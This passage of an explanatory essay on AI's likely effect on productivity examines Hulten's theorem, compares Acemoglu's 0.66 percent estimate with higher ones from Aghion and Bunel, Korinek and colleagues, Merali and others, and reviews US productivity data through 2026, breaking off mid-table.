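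Moving workers also matters more in such an economy. An hour of work that moves to this workshop from a firm where it added $60 raises output by $15, and a move the other way lowers output by the same amount, however small the improvement that caused the move. These gains and losses no longer shrink with the square of the improvement, so the theorem's estimate can be too high or too low even for tiny improvements.

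The distortions in the US economy appear large. The EconomicDynamics Research Agenda essay estimates that eliminating the gap between prices and costs would have raised TFP by about 20 percent in 2015. It also attributes about half of TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 to a better distribution of resources among firms. If AI shifted much business from one set of firms to another, the effect could be as large as a predicted gain of 1 or 2 percent.

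The theorem also assumes that firms have had time to adjust. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, consider a 5 percent fall in productivity in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. Once firms have adjusted, the loss is about $25 billion, as the theorem predicts. But if factories suddenly have 5 percent fewer chips and cannot find others, they also make 5 percent fewer of the cars, phones and other goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is roughly $250 billion. A sudden improvement is not multiplied in this way, because a car factory with 5 percent more chips than it needs does not make more cars.

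Labor and capital must also stay the same, because the theorem measures the gain in TFP. In practice, higher productivity leads firms to build more equipment, which raises output further. An earlier study by Hulten attributed 34 percent of US growth from 1948 to 1966 to productivity growth by the conventional method, and nearly 64 percent after counting the additional capital that productivity growth had made possible.

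For free cognitive labor, though, the theorem's most important condition is that the change must be small. The economist Larry Summers, quoted by Elliott and Jackson, mocked this limitation with a hypothetical power failure. Electricity is about 4 percent of the economy, so someone applying the theorem would conclude that losing 80 percent of electricity could reduce output by only about 3 percent, when in fact almost all of the economy would stop running.

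The theorem fails in this case because electricity is a complement to most other inputs, so its share of spending does not stay at 4 percent. The share rises as power becomes scarce, so each further loss does more damage, and falls as power becomes abundant, so each further improvement adds less. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large changes by tracking how spending shares move. In their model of the US economy, the changing shares made bad shocks worse and good shocks less beneficial, and almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. They also found that spending had gradually shifted toward industries with slow productivity growth, which took 20 percentage points off the growth of US TFP between 1948 and 2014.

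Walmart, by contrast, is a substitute for other shops. If it became much more efficient, it would take their customers and its share would rise, so later improvements would add more to output. A large fall in the price of thinking could raise or lower thinking's share, depending on the elasticity of substitution.

### Two ways of counting a saving

Economists who use the theorem measure savings in two main ways. If the cost of a task falls from $1 to c dollars, some use the fraction of the cost saved, 1 − c, and others use the natural logarithm of the productivity gain, ln(1/c). For a 10 percent saving, these are 0.100 and 0.105, so the choice hardly matters. For a 90 percent saving, they are 0.9 and 2.3, so the second measure is about two and a half times the first.

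The logarithm comes from dividing a large change into many small ones and applying the theorem to each. A fall in the price of thinking from $60 an hour to $30 counts as 0.69, and so does a fall from $30 to $15. The percentage method divides both falls by the original $60, so it counts the first as 0.50 and the second as 0.25.

The table applies both methods to cognitive labor, with a share of 37 percent of GDP and a starting price of $60 an hour. The last column converts the logarithms back into percentages.

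| New price per hour | Saving | Gain in output, counting percentages | Gain in output, counting logarithms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $54 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| $30 | 50% | 19% | 29% |
| $6 | 90% | 33% | 134% |
| $2 | 97% | 36% | 252% |
| $0.60 | 99% | 37% | 450% |
| $0 | 100% | 37% | infinite |

The percentage method adds up what people save on the thinking they already buy. It leaves out the value of the additional thinking they would buy at a lower price, so the gain can never exceed 37 percent. The logarithmic method assumes that people always spend 37 percent of GDP on thinking, however cheap it gets. Each halving of the price then multiplies output by about 1.29, and the gain has no upper limit because the price can keep halving without reaching zero. After twenty halvings, the economy would be about 169 times as large, with the same number of carpenters, trucks and building sites.

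Recent studies of AI have used both methods. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, points out that Acemoglu measured savings as percentages, whereas Anthropic used logarithms in its study of conversations with Claude. A task done in a fifth of the time counts as 0.8 by Acemoglu's method and 1.6 by Anthropic's. Adhikari considers the percentage method accurate for tasks done up to 1.6 times as fast, and too low for those done 9 to 12 times as fast. But even at 1.6 times, the methods give 0.38 and 0.47, and the higher figure is right only if the task's share of spending stays constant.

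Some researchers use a third method, which counts the percentage rise in productivity. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran an experiment with over 500 professionals and projected that AI would make workers 175 percent more productive at exposed tasks. Merali multiplied 1.75 by the exposed share of tasks, 19.9 percent, and by a labor share of 57 percent to get a gain in output of about 20 percent. Yet a 175 percent rise in productivity saves 64 percent of the cost of the work, and counting only those savings would make the gain about 7 percent. Using the logarithm of the productivity increase would make it a little over 11 percent. The exposed tasks cost only 11.3 percent of GDP, so Merali's 20 percent must include a large value for additional work, which would be correct if the elasticity of substitution were 2.

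For moderate changes in cost, logarithms and percentages give fairly close results. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work by 2030 and lowers its cost by about 36 percent. The TFP gain is 3.2 percent using logarithms, 2.6 percent using percentages, and 2.9 percent in the exact solution of their model. The exact figure falls between the other two because the model sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.5. When tasks become cheaper, people buy more of them, but the share of spending on them still shrinks.

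If thinking became free, the two methods would put the gain in output at 37 percent and infinity, and Hulten's theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The theorem describes how output responds to a small change from today's price, at which payments for thinking make up 37 percent of GDP. To estimate the gain from a price of zero, we would also need to know how that share would change as the price fell.

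## Acemoglu's estimate of less than one percent in ten years

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. At the 2026 level of national income, that gain would raise annual output by about $210 billion. It amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, compared with TFP growth of 0.8 percent in US private business in 2025. Acemoglu published the estimate in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, after circulating a draft in April 2024. He applies Hulten's theorem, and his main calculation multiplies four numbers.

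### Where the four numbers come from

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that firms could profitably hand to AI, labor's share of the cost of such tasks, and the percentage saved on that labor:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 = 0.0066

The table follows the calculation through an economy of $32.2 trillion a year.

| What is left after each step | Multiply by | Share of GDP | Dollars a year |
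|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All output | | 100% | 32.2 trillion |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 20% | 6.4 trillion |
| Exposed tasks that AI could do profitably | 0.23 | 4.6% | 1.5 trillion |
| Labor's part of their cost | 0.535 | 2.5% | 790 billion |
| Saving on that labor | 0.27 | 0.66% | 210 billion |

An online calculator, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lets readers replace any of these numbers with their own.

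The 20 percent comes from the strict reading of Eloundou and co-authors' exposure ratings, which in effect counts only tasks that AI could do almost entirely.

Acemoglu took the 23 percent from *Beyond AI Exposure* by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that the software might do, including checking products at the end of an assembly line and looking for anomalies in medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years, and compared that cost with what firms pay workers to do the task.

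Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. But a typical system would cost almost $1.8 million to engineer and about $240,000 a year to maintain, so automating the checks would not be worthwhile. Across US businesses, they found that automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 23 percent of wages for vision tasks. Acemoglu applied this percentage to every kind of exposed task.

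The 27 percent is the average of the speed gains in two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited white-collar workers online and gave them writing tasks, such as press releases and short reports, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. People with access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, finished 40 percent faster, and their work scored 18 percent higher for quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a customer service company that gave some of its staff an AI tool that suggested replies. These employees resolved customers' problems about 14 percent faster. Most of the benefit went to weaker performers, and the best fifth did not improve.

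Acemoglu treats the time saved in these experiments as a saving in labor costs and ignores changes in quality. His main estimate excludes a third experiment, in which Peng and co-authors (2023) asked freelance programmers to write a small web server. Those using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56 percent faster. Acemoglu thought the result would not apply to most other work, because the task was very well defined and the assistant had trained extensively on similar code. Including the experiment would raise the average saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent.

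Exposed work also uses offices, computers and other capital, on which the experiments showed no saving. In the industries where people do this work, labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs. Saving 27 percent of labor costs therefore saves 14.4 percent of total costs.

### From TFP to GDP

GDP grows by more than TFP because firms also add equipment. In Acemoglu's simplest case, the capital stock grows at the same rate as output. Capital earns 43 percent of income in US private business, so each 1 percent of extra capital adds 0.43 percent to output. If g is the growth of GDP, then

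g = TFP gain + 0.43 × g

and g is the TFP gain divided by 0.57, or about 1.75 times as large. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent.

Acemoglu also considers a larger investment boom, in which firms add capital as they did after earlier waves of automation. GDP then rises by up to 1.56 percent. This estimate assumes that all the new investment happens within the ten years and that financing it does not become more expensive. Consumers also don't benefit from all of the additional GDP, because some of it is used to build equipment.

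### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. He calls a task easy to learn if people can reliably observe success and if success depends in a simple way on what someone does. Boiling an egg and verifying the identity of someone locked out of an account are both easy. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because many conditions and past events could be involved, and there is no large collection of cases in which the right answer is known. An AI model would have to learn mainly from what doctors usually do, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as an average doctor.

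A programming problem can be very difficult for a person and still be easy for AI to learn in this sense, because running the program shows whether it works. AI saves the most on tasks that are easy for it to learn and expensive to have people do.

To estimate how much exposed work is easy, Acemoglu's research assistant sorted 500 tasks by hand. A statistical model trained on those tasks and other clues then classified all 4,089 exposed tasks. Verbs such as "compute," "draft" and "transcribe" indicated easy tasks, while "advise," "diagnose" and "hire" indicated hard ones. The model gave a 98 percent probability that maintaining equipment service records is easy, but only about 10 percent for interviewing credit card applicants. Weighted by pay, 73 percent of exposed work was easy.

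No experiment had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7 percent of labor costs, half the saving in the customer service study. That is about 3.7 percent of total costs. The TFP gain becomes

0.046 × (0.73 × 0.144 + 0.27 × 0.037) = 0.0053

or 0.53 percent. With the simpler assumption about investment, GDP rises by 0.93 percent, which is the bottom of Acemoglu's range. The draft had slightly higher figures for TFP. Acemoglu put the gain there at 0.71 percent, or about 0.55 percent after allowing for hard tasks, and people still quote both numbers.

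The distinction between easy and hard tasks is useful, and software, where tests can show whether a program works, is one of the fields in which AI has improved fastest. But Acemoglu acknowledges that the 7 percent is a guess, and it has little effect on the result. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be 0.48 percent.

### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists several ways AI could raise productivity but estimates the effects of only two, taking over tasks from people and helping people do their existing tasks better. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, such as automated stock control, IT security and quality checks. He argues that these improvements matter little because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over.

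New tasks are a more important omission. An electrician with reliable instructions for an unfamiliar fault could make repairs that would otherwise need a specialist, and teachers could plan different lessons for groups of students struggling with different parts of a course. Acemoglu says new tasks were important to the gains from electricity and the internet, and that those created by AI could be worth more than all the savings on existing work. He excludes them partly because they are difficult to measure and partly because he thinks the AI industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data. He also expects some new tasks, such as designing manipulative advertising, to be harmful, so GDP could rise while people became worse off.

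Third, the estimate leaves out science. If AI changed how people make discoveries, it could keep raising productivity long after firms finished automating their existing tasks. Acemoglu judged in 2024 that large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years. That judgment seems weaker now that AI systems do a growing amount of research, although a discovery can take years to affect production.

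The calculation also leaves out factors that would lower the estimate. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and Acemoglu doubted that small and medium-sized firms would catch up quickly. Firms also have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology, and one model he cites predicts that digital technologies take at least 20 years to yield benefits. He calls 0.66 percent an upper bound largely because the calculation ignores these delays. But it would be an upper bound only if the delays reduced output by more than new tasks and scientific discoveries added to it.

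### Newer systems and slow adoption

The experiments behind the 27 percent tested AI systems that are now several generations old. People used them for half-hour writing tasks and replies to customers. In late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the saving on work that suits them is probably much larger than 27 percent. The exposure ratings are somewhat less outdated, because they allowed for software that developers had not yet built on top of language models.

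According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to use AI in production. He had made a similar argument in a July essay, which appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He wrote that impressive results in a laboratory, where tasks are clearly defined, do not transfer quickly to workplaces. The speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from the technology over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. Acemoglu still expected AI to replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years.

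Evidence from 2026 partly supports Acemoglu. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity so far appeared small. But they also found that adoption was growing rapidly. A slow start could still lead to a large effect by the tenth year, especially if agents come to need less supervision and reorganization than the chatbots of 2023. The history of dictation software is also weak evidence about agents, because agents can do many kinds of work and sometimes help set up the systems they need.

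### Why 23 percent may be too low for language models

The 23 percent is the most doubtful of the four numbers. Acemoglu concedes that applying it beyond computer vision is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no comparable figure for other kinds of AI. Vision tasks account for only 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming, so the share of all exposed work included in the estimate is based on a small and unusual part of the economy.

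Acemoglu uses this figure as a ten-year forecast, although Svanberg and colleagues calculated only what would be worth automating at the prices of the time. He did test what would happen if costs fell by 10 percent a year, which raised the share to about 30 percent. He considered that rate of decline quite aggressive, since cheaper chips do not make programmers or data cheaper.

The 23 percent depends heavily on how much each firm must pay for the system. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that each firm would build its own, and most firms are too small to recover the cost. If data and computing were free and each firm needed only a small engineering team, the tasks worth automating would account for 49 percent of the pay for vision tasks. If one system could do a given task for every firm in the country, the share would be 88 percent.

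The next table puts these shares into Acemoglu's formula and leaves his other numbers unchanged.

| Assumption about the AI system | Exposed work worth automating | TFP gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each firm builds its own | 23% | 0.66% |
| The same, with costs falling 10 percent a year | 30% | 0.9% |
| Each firm needs only a small engineering team | 49% | 1.4% |
| One system serves the whole economy | 88% | 2.5% |
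| Every exposed task is worth automating | 100% | 2.9% |

Language models are closer to the shared system than to the custom-built one. A law firm can subscribe to a model for help with contracts, and millions of other customers can use the same model. Svanberg and colleagues observe that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones do, but that firms would still have to adapt a language model to specialized knowledge, such as the details of their own products. They also doubt that shared vision systems would spread quickly, because firms resist change and may not want to give their data to a supplier.

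Several of the same researchers followed up with *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. They found that only about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating if each firm acted alone, which would halve Acemoglu's result. But the share rose substantially when many firms used the same service, and they expect the total to be considerably larger once language models are included.

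The 23 percent and the 27 percent are also mismatched. Svanberg and colleagues asked when a firm should pay for a system that replaces a person at a task. In the experiments, people kept doing their tasks with help from an AI assistant. An assistant that saves a quarter of someone's time can be worthwhile even where a full replacement would be far too expensive, so the two numbers together probably understate the gain from assistance. A system that did replace the person would save their full pay for the task minus the cost of the system, and that saving could be much more than 27 percent.

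### Savings that grow over the decade

Acemoglu assumes that AI will still save 27 percent in the tenth year, as it did in the original experiments. Merali measured how savings changed as models improved by giving consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models released at different times. Each additional year of model progress cut the time people needed for a task by about 8 percent.

We can put this trend into Acemoglu's formula. If AI saves 27 percent at the start, a task that used to take 100 minutes takes 73. After ten years of 8 percent annual reductions, it takes 32 minutes, a saving of 68 percent. With the other three numbers unchanged, the TFP gain rises from 0.66 to about 1.7 percent. Merali's own projection is about 20 percent. Merali measures savings differently and doesn't account for whether automation is profitable, and the second difference alone makes the result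 more than four times as large.

Ten years of steady 8 percent reductions is a long extrapolation from models released over less than three years. Merali also found much smaller gains on tasks that required several steps in other software. Access to AI increased participants' earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, compared with $0.34 on tasks such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants could use AI only through a basic chat window, so today's agents would probably do better on the multi-step tasks.

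Merali also found that larger models produced better work on their own, but the work people produced with their help did not improve in the same way. Acemoglu could take this as a sign that better models add less in real workplaces than in tests. It could also mean that the people using the models limited the quality of the work, in which case firms would gain more by letting AI do the whole task.

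Since the formula multiplies its terms, several moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If the saving grew to 68 percent and it were worth automating 88 percent of exposed work, the gain would be 6.4 percent, almost ten times the original estimate. That figure would still include only the narrow set of tasks that Acemoglu classed as exposed in 2024.

### A forecast of adoption

Acemoglu accepts that AI could do more than this. In an interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, he said, "It's not that you cannot get big productivity gains from automation." He argued that a firm benefits only if a machine does a task much more cheaply or much better than a person, and that the cost of fitting the machine into the business can use up a small advantage. Acemoglu's paper concludes that much bigger gains are possible if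 the industry concentrates on giving workers reliable information.

The 0.66 percent is therefore a forecast of how much businesses will use AI by about the mid-2030s and how much they will save. A scenario with free cognitive labor assumes low prices and widespread use, so a much larger estimate for it would not contradict Acemoglu's forecast. If the labor in the tasks he expects firms to hand over to AI cost nothing, his formula would give a gain of 2.5 percent. If the labor in every exposed task were free, the gain would be about 11 percent. Including all the work that people in cognitive occupations do would raise it to 37 percent, before counting any additional thinking.

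## Other estimates from the same formula, and the data so far

Several other economists have put their own numbers into the formula Acemoglu used. Their estimates of the gain in TFP range from under 1 percent to about 20 percent.

### Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, published their version two months after Acemoglu's draft. They kept the draft's labor share of 57 percent and replaced the other three numbers:

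0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

The estimated gain is 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. The share of exposed work is three times his, the share of that work worth automating is a little over twice his, and the saving is about one and a half times his.

The 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and co-authors (2023), who rated exposure by the abilities that work requires instead of by its tasks. Aghion and Bunel also cite a task-based estimate of 18.5 percent for advanced countries. A broad definition of exposure makes the saving in the third term harder to justify, because the experiments measured it on short tasks that suited AI well. Someone whose job draws heavily on reading and reasoning may still spend much of the day on work where AI saves far less.

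Aghion and Bunel took the 50 percent from projections by Svanberg and colleagues of the share of computer vision tasks that would become worth automating as systems got cheaper. That share reaches about 50 percent within ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend for computing, and about 80 percent if they halve every year. Allowing for falling costs is more realistic than holding the share at 23 percent, but 22 percent a year is more than twice the decline that Acemoglu considered aggressive.

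The 40 percent saving is an average that includes the programming experiment Acemoglu left out. For customer service staff, it uses the gain of about 25 percent they reached after a few months with their AI tool, while Acemoglu used 14 percent.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each input. Multiplying the lowest values produces a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, and multiplying the highest produces 12.4 percent.

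Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without the formula, by comparing it to earlier technological waves. Labor productivity in Europe grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States it grew 0.8 points a year faster during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. A similar wave from AI would add 8 to 14 percent to output per hour over ten years. Gains larger than Acemoglu estimates for AI have therefore happened before, though this doesn't establish that AI will produce one. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large firms control much of the computing power and data that AI needs, and could keep out competitors.

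### Allowing for slow adoption

Arnon adds a term to the formula to account for how much of the profitable work firms have moved to AI by a given year. The term is based on how quickly workers adopted earlier technologies such as personal computers, the internet and cloud services. Typically, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using the new technology ten years after its launch, and adoption then slowed sharply.

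In this projection, AI eventually affects just under 10 percent of today's GDP, because 40 percent is exposed and 23 percent of that is worth automating. That share rises to around 15 percent over two decades, as automation becomes profitable for more tasks and the most exposed industries outgrow the rest. Savings on labor rise from 25 to 40 percent. With labor at 57 percent of costs, the formula gives a TFP gain of 1.3 percent at the starting values and 3.4 percent at the later ones. Arnon projects that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

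The effect on yearly growth is therefore small and mostly temporary. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032. The contribution then shrinks to a little under 0.04 points and stays there, because industries with faster productivity growth by then make up a larger share of the economy. Arnon's exposure figure is twice Acemoglu's, but Arnon keeps the 23 percent, so the ten-year result is only a little over twice Acemoglu's.

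*Miracle or Myth*, an OECD working paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimates AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or roughly 2.5 to 6 percent over ten years. Its estimate for labor productivity growth is 0.4 to 0.9 points a year. Like the other estimates, these combine measured savings, exposure and likely adoption. The paper adds up the effects using a model of many industries that buy from one another, so cheaper legal work, for example, can also lower costs for a manufacturer that uses lawyers.

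### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the formula to compare possible futures, and they attach no probabilities to them. They multiply the labor share by the share of tasks that AI affects, the fraction of that work people actually do with AI, and the gain on it, measured as a logarithm. In their middle scenario, which they call "substantial change," AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks at the start of 2030 and people use it for 40 percent of that work. The gain of 0.45 means the work costs about 36 percent less. TFP then rises by

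0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. The full model gives 3.1 percent, including a very small contribution from faster research.

The modest scenario uses lower values for all three AI inputs and gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent, close to Acemoglu's, though it arrives by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, does 60 percent of the work in them and cuts the cost of that work by 55 percent. The formula then gives a logarithmic gain of 0.144, or 15.5 percent. The full model gives a smaller gain, 13.4 percent, because people spend a smaller share of their money on the tasks that have become cheaper.

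GDP rises by more than TFP in all three cases. In 2030 it is 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, puts GDP that year at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. The economy is then growing at 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year.

The difference between GDP and TFP in the middle scenario comes mainly from new equipment. In that scenario, AI does three-quarters of its work without a person, and that work requires chips, data centers and other capital instead of salaried workers. The added demand for capital raises the return its owners earn by 4.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in that return increases the capital stock by 3 percent, so the stock grows by 13.8 percent.

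Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so 13.8 percent more capital adds roughly 5.5 percent to output. Adding the TFP gain of 3.1 percent makes 8.6 percent. Employment falls by about 0.8 percent because some people who lost cognitive work are still looking for other jobs, and this subtracts half a percentage point. The total of 8.1 percent is slightly below the model's 8.3 percent because capital's share of income rises to 44 percent.

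Workers receive little of the additional output by 2030. In the middle scenario, the average wage is 2.1 percent higher than without AI, with pay 0.3 percent lower in cognitive occupations and 5.9 percent higher in others. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total labor income hardly changes, because the economy is 32 percent larger and 45 percent of it equals about 60 percent of the original one.

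Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI, and put the answers into the model. The typical answers imply that GDP will be about 10 percent higher by 2030. But respondents disagreed widely. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

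### How much AI saves on a task

The saving is hard to establish even for tasks that people already do with AI. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios with logarithmic gains of 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and on firms that use AI heavily. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated a gain of 1.6, or finishing a task in about a fifth of the time, in Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude. If that gain applied to all the work AI does in the middle scenario, TFP would rise by about 12 percent instead of 3.

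Estimates from conversations may overstate the saving. They leave out the time people later spend checking the answer, correcting it or getting a colleague to approve it, and people probably bring AI the tasks it handles best. Field trials include more of this work, but they take time to run, so they tend to test older models. The modest scenario keeps the gain at 0.30, and even the extreme scenario reaches only 0.80 by 2030, half the figure from the conversations.

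Merali's projection of about 20 percent also depends on a large productivity gain per task, 175 percent. In the experiment, people with access to AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute, before bonuses, than people without it. Because each task paid a fixed fee, this mostly measures speed. Merali then assumed that better models would keep cutting the time per task by 8 percent a year. After five years, a task would take 66 percent as long as it does with the tested models, and workers would be 1.813 / 0.66, or about 2.75, times as productive as people without AI.

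Merali used the fifth year to represent the whole decade. But the gain at the end of the decade depends on productivity in the tenth year, when the same trend would make workers 317 percent more productive and the formula would give a gain of 36 percent. Measured as a cost saving, the improvement would grow only from 64 percent in the fifth year to 76 percent in the tenth, raising the gain from about 7 to 9 percent. A forecast that uses productivity increases rather than cost savings is therefore much more sensitive to how long the trend lasts.

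Merali leaves out the profitability term, assuming that the cost of running a model is negligible compared with professional wages. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) distinguish this running cost from the cost of fitting AI into a firm's own systems, which is often high and hard to observe. Merali's assumption does not account for the cost of fitting AI into those systems.

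Restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent reduces the gain from 19.9 to 4.6 percent, and also counting only cost savings reduces it to 1.7 percent. Using Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent instead would give about 10 percent before limiting the count to cost savings. Most of the difference between Merali's result and the lower ones still comes from the missing term and the way of counting, neither of which the experiment tested.

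The trend is also less certain for some kinds of work. For analysis and writing, each year of model progress cut task times by about 10.7 percent. For tasks that required several steps in other software, the estimate was 4.8 percent, and the true effect could be zero.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts the different measures of savings into percentages of labor cost. For Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the first column is the share of tasks that AI affects by 2030.

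| Estimate | Work AI could do | Part of it done with AI | Saving | TFP gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Arnon, by 2035 | 40% | 23% in the long run | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% |
| *Miracle or Myth*, ten years | from exposure ratings | likely adoption rates | from existing studies | 2.5 to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, ten years | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
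| Korinek and colleagues, modest, by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| The same, middle | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| The same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |
| Merali, ten years | 20% | 100% | 64% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of the economy's work that AI does, and differences in this share explain much of the spread in the results. The share is 4 to 5 percent for Acemoglu and the modest scenario, whose results are nearly the same. It is 12 percent in the middle scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. Aghion and Bunel also get 30 percent, but their TFP gain is about half that of the extreme scenario because they assume a smaller saving and count it as a percentage.

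AI does 20 percent of the work in Merali's estimate, less than in two of the others, but the gain is the largest in the table because of how Merali counts it.

These inputs can't be observed in advance, and several of the studies use the same ones, so two estimates may agree only because they share a source.

### What the productivity figures show

US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives revised figures for the third quarter of 2026, when productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so the recent pace is a return to normal. Productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter,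 the highest since 2020, but quarterly rates vary widely.

The faster growth began too early for generative AI to be the main cause, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly reflects earlier developments, although they expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects. An article in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, points to changes in who is working. Tighter immigration policy has reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This raises the national average output per hour even if nobody becomes more productive.

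If AI were already raising productivity substantially, the effect should appear first in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues compared productivity growth in three groups of industries, sorted by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, than in less exposed industries such as construction and hospitality. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, and the most exposed group was already ahead before generative AI, so its lead is not evidence that the technology had an effect. A widening gap would be better evidence, though it could have other causes.

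Findings from other studies are also mixed. The BEA working paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds some evidence that AI has raised productivity, but the result weakens under different assumptions about when AI use became widespread. In March 2026, Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that the bank's economists had found no meaningful link between the two across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

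Those two findings are compatible if people use AI for only a small part of their work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured. The gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from lower costs. The formula includes only savings on existing work, so it would miss much of the gain from innovation and demand.

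Official statistics may also miss some gains. A firm that spends months redesigning its work around AI pays for the staff time immediately, but the national accounts don't fully count the new way of working as an investment. In services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue, a fall in prices can look like a fall in output. But building data centers adds to GDP right away, so strong GDP growth during the construction boom doesn't show that the firms using AI have become more productive.

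### Why small effects so far fit very different futures

The formula itself predicts that the effect should still be small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of the work in them. AI was therefore involved in only 1.4 percent of all work. At a logarithmic gain of 0.35, the effect on TFP is

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003

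or 0.3 percent. That is worth just under $100 billion a year, but it accumulated over a couple of years and is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the revision to 2.4 percent a few weeks later was as large as this entire effect.

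All three scenarios start from the same estimates of how many tasks AI affected and how much people used it in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues assume that both then follow S-shaped curves to their 2030 values, and that the gain per task changes steadily. The next table shows the total TFP gain from AI up to each date, calculated by putting those paths into the formula. It slightly overstates the largest gain for the reason given above.

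| Date | Modest | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-2026 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
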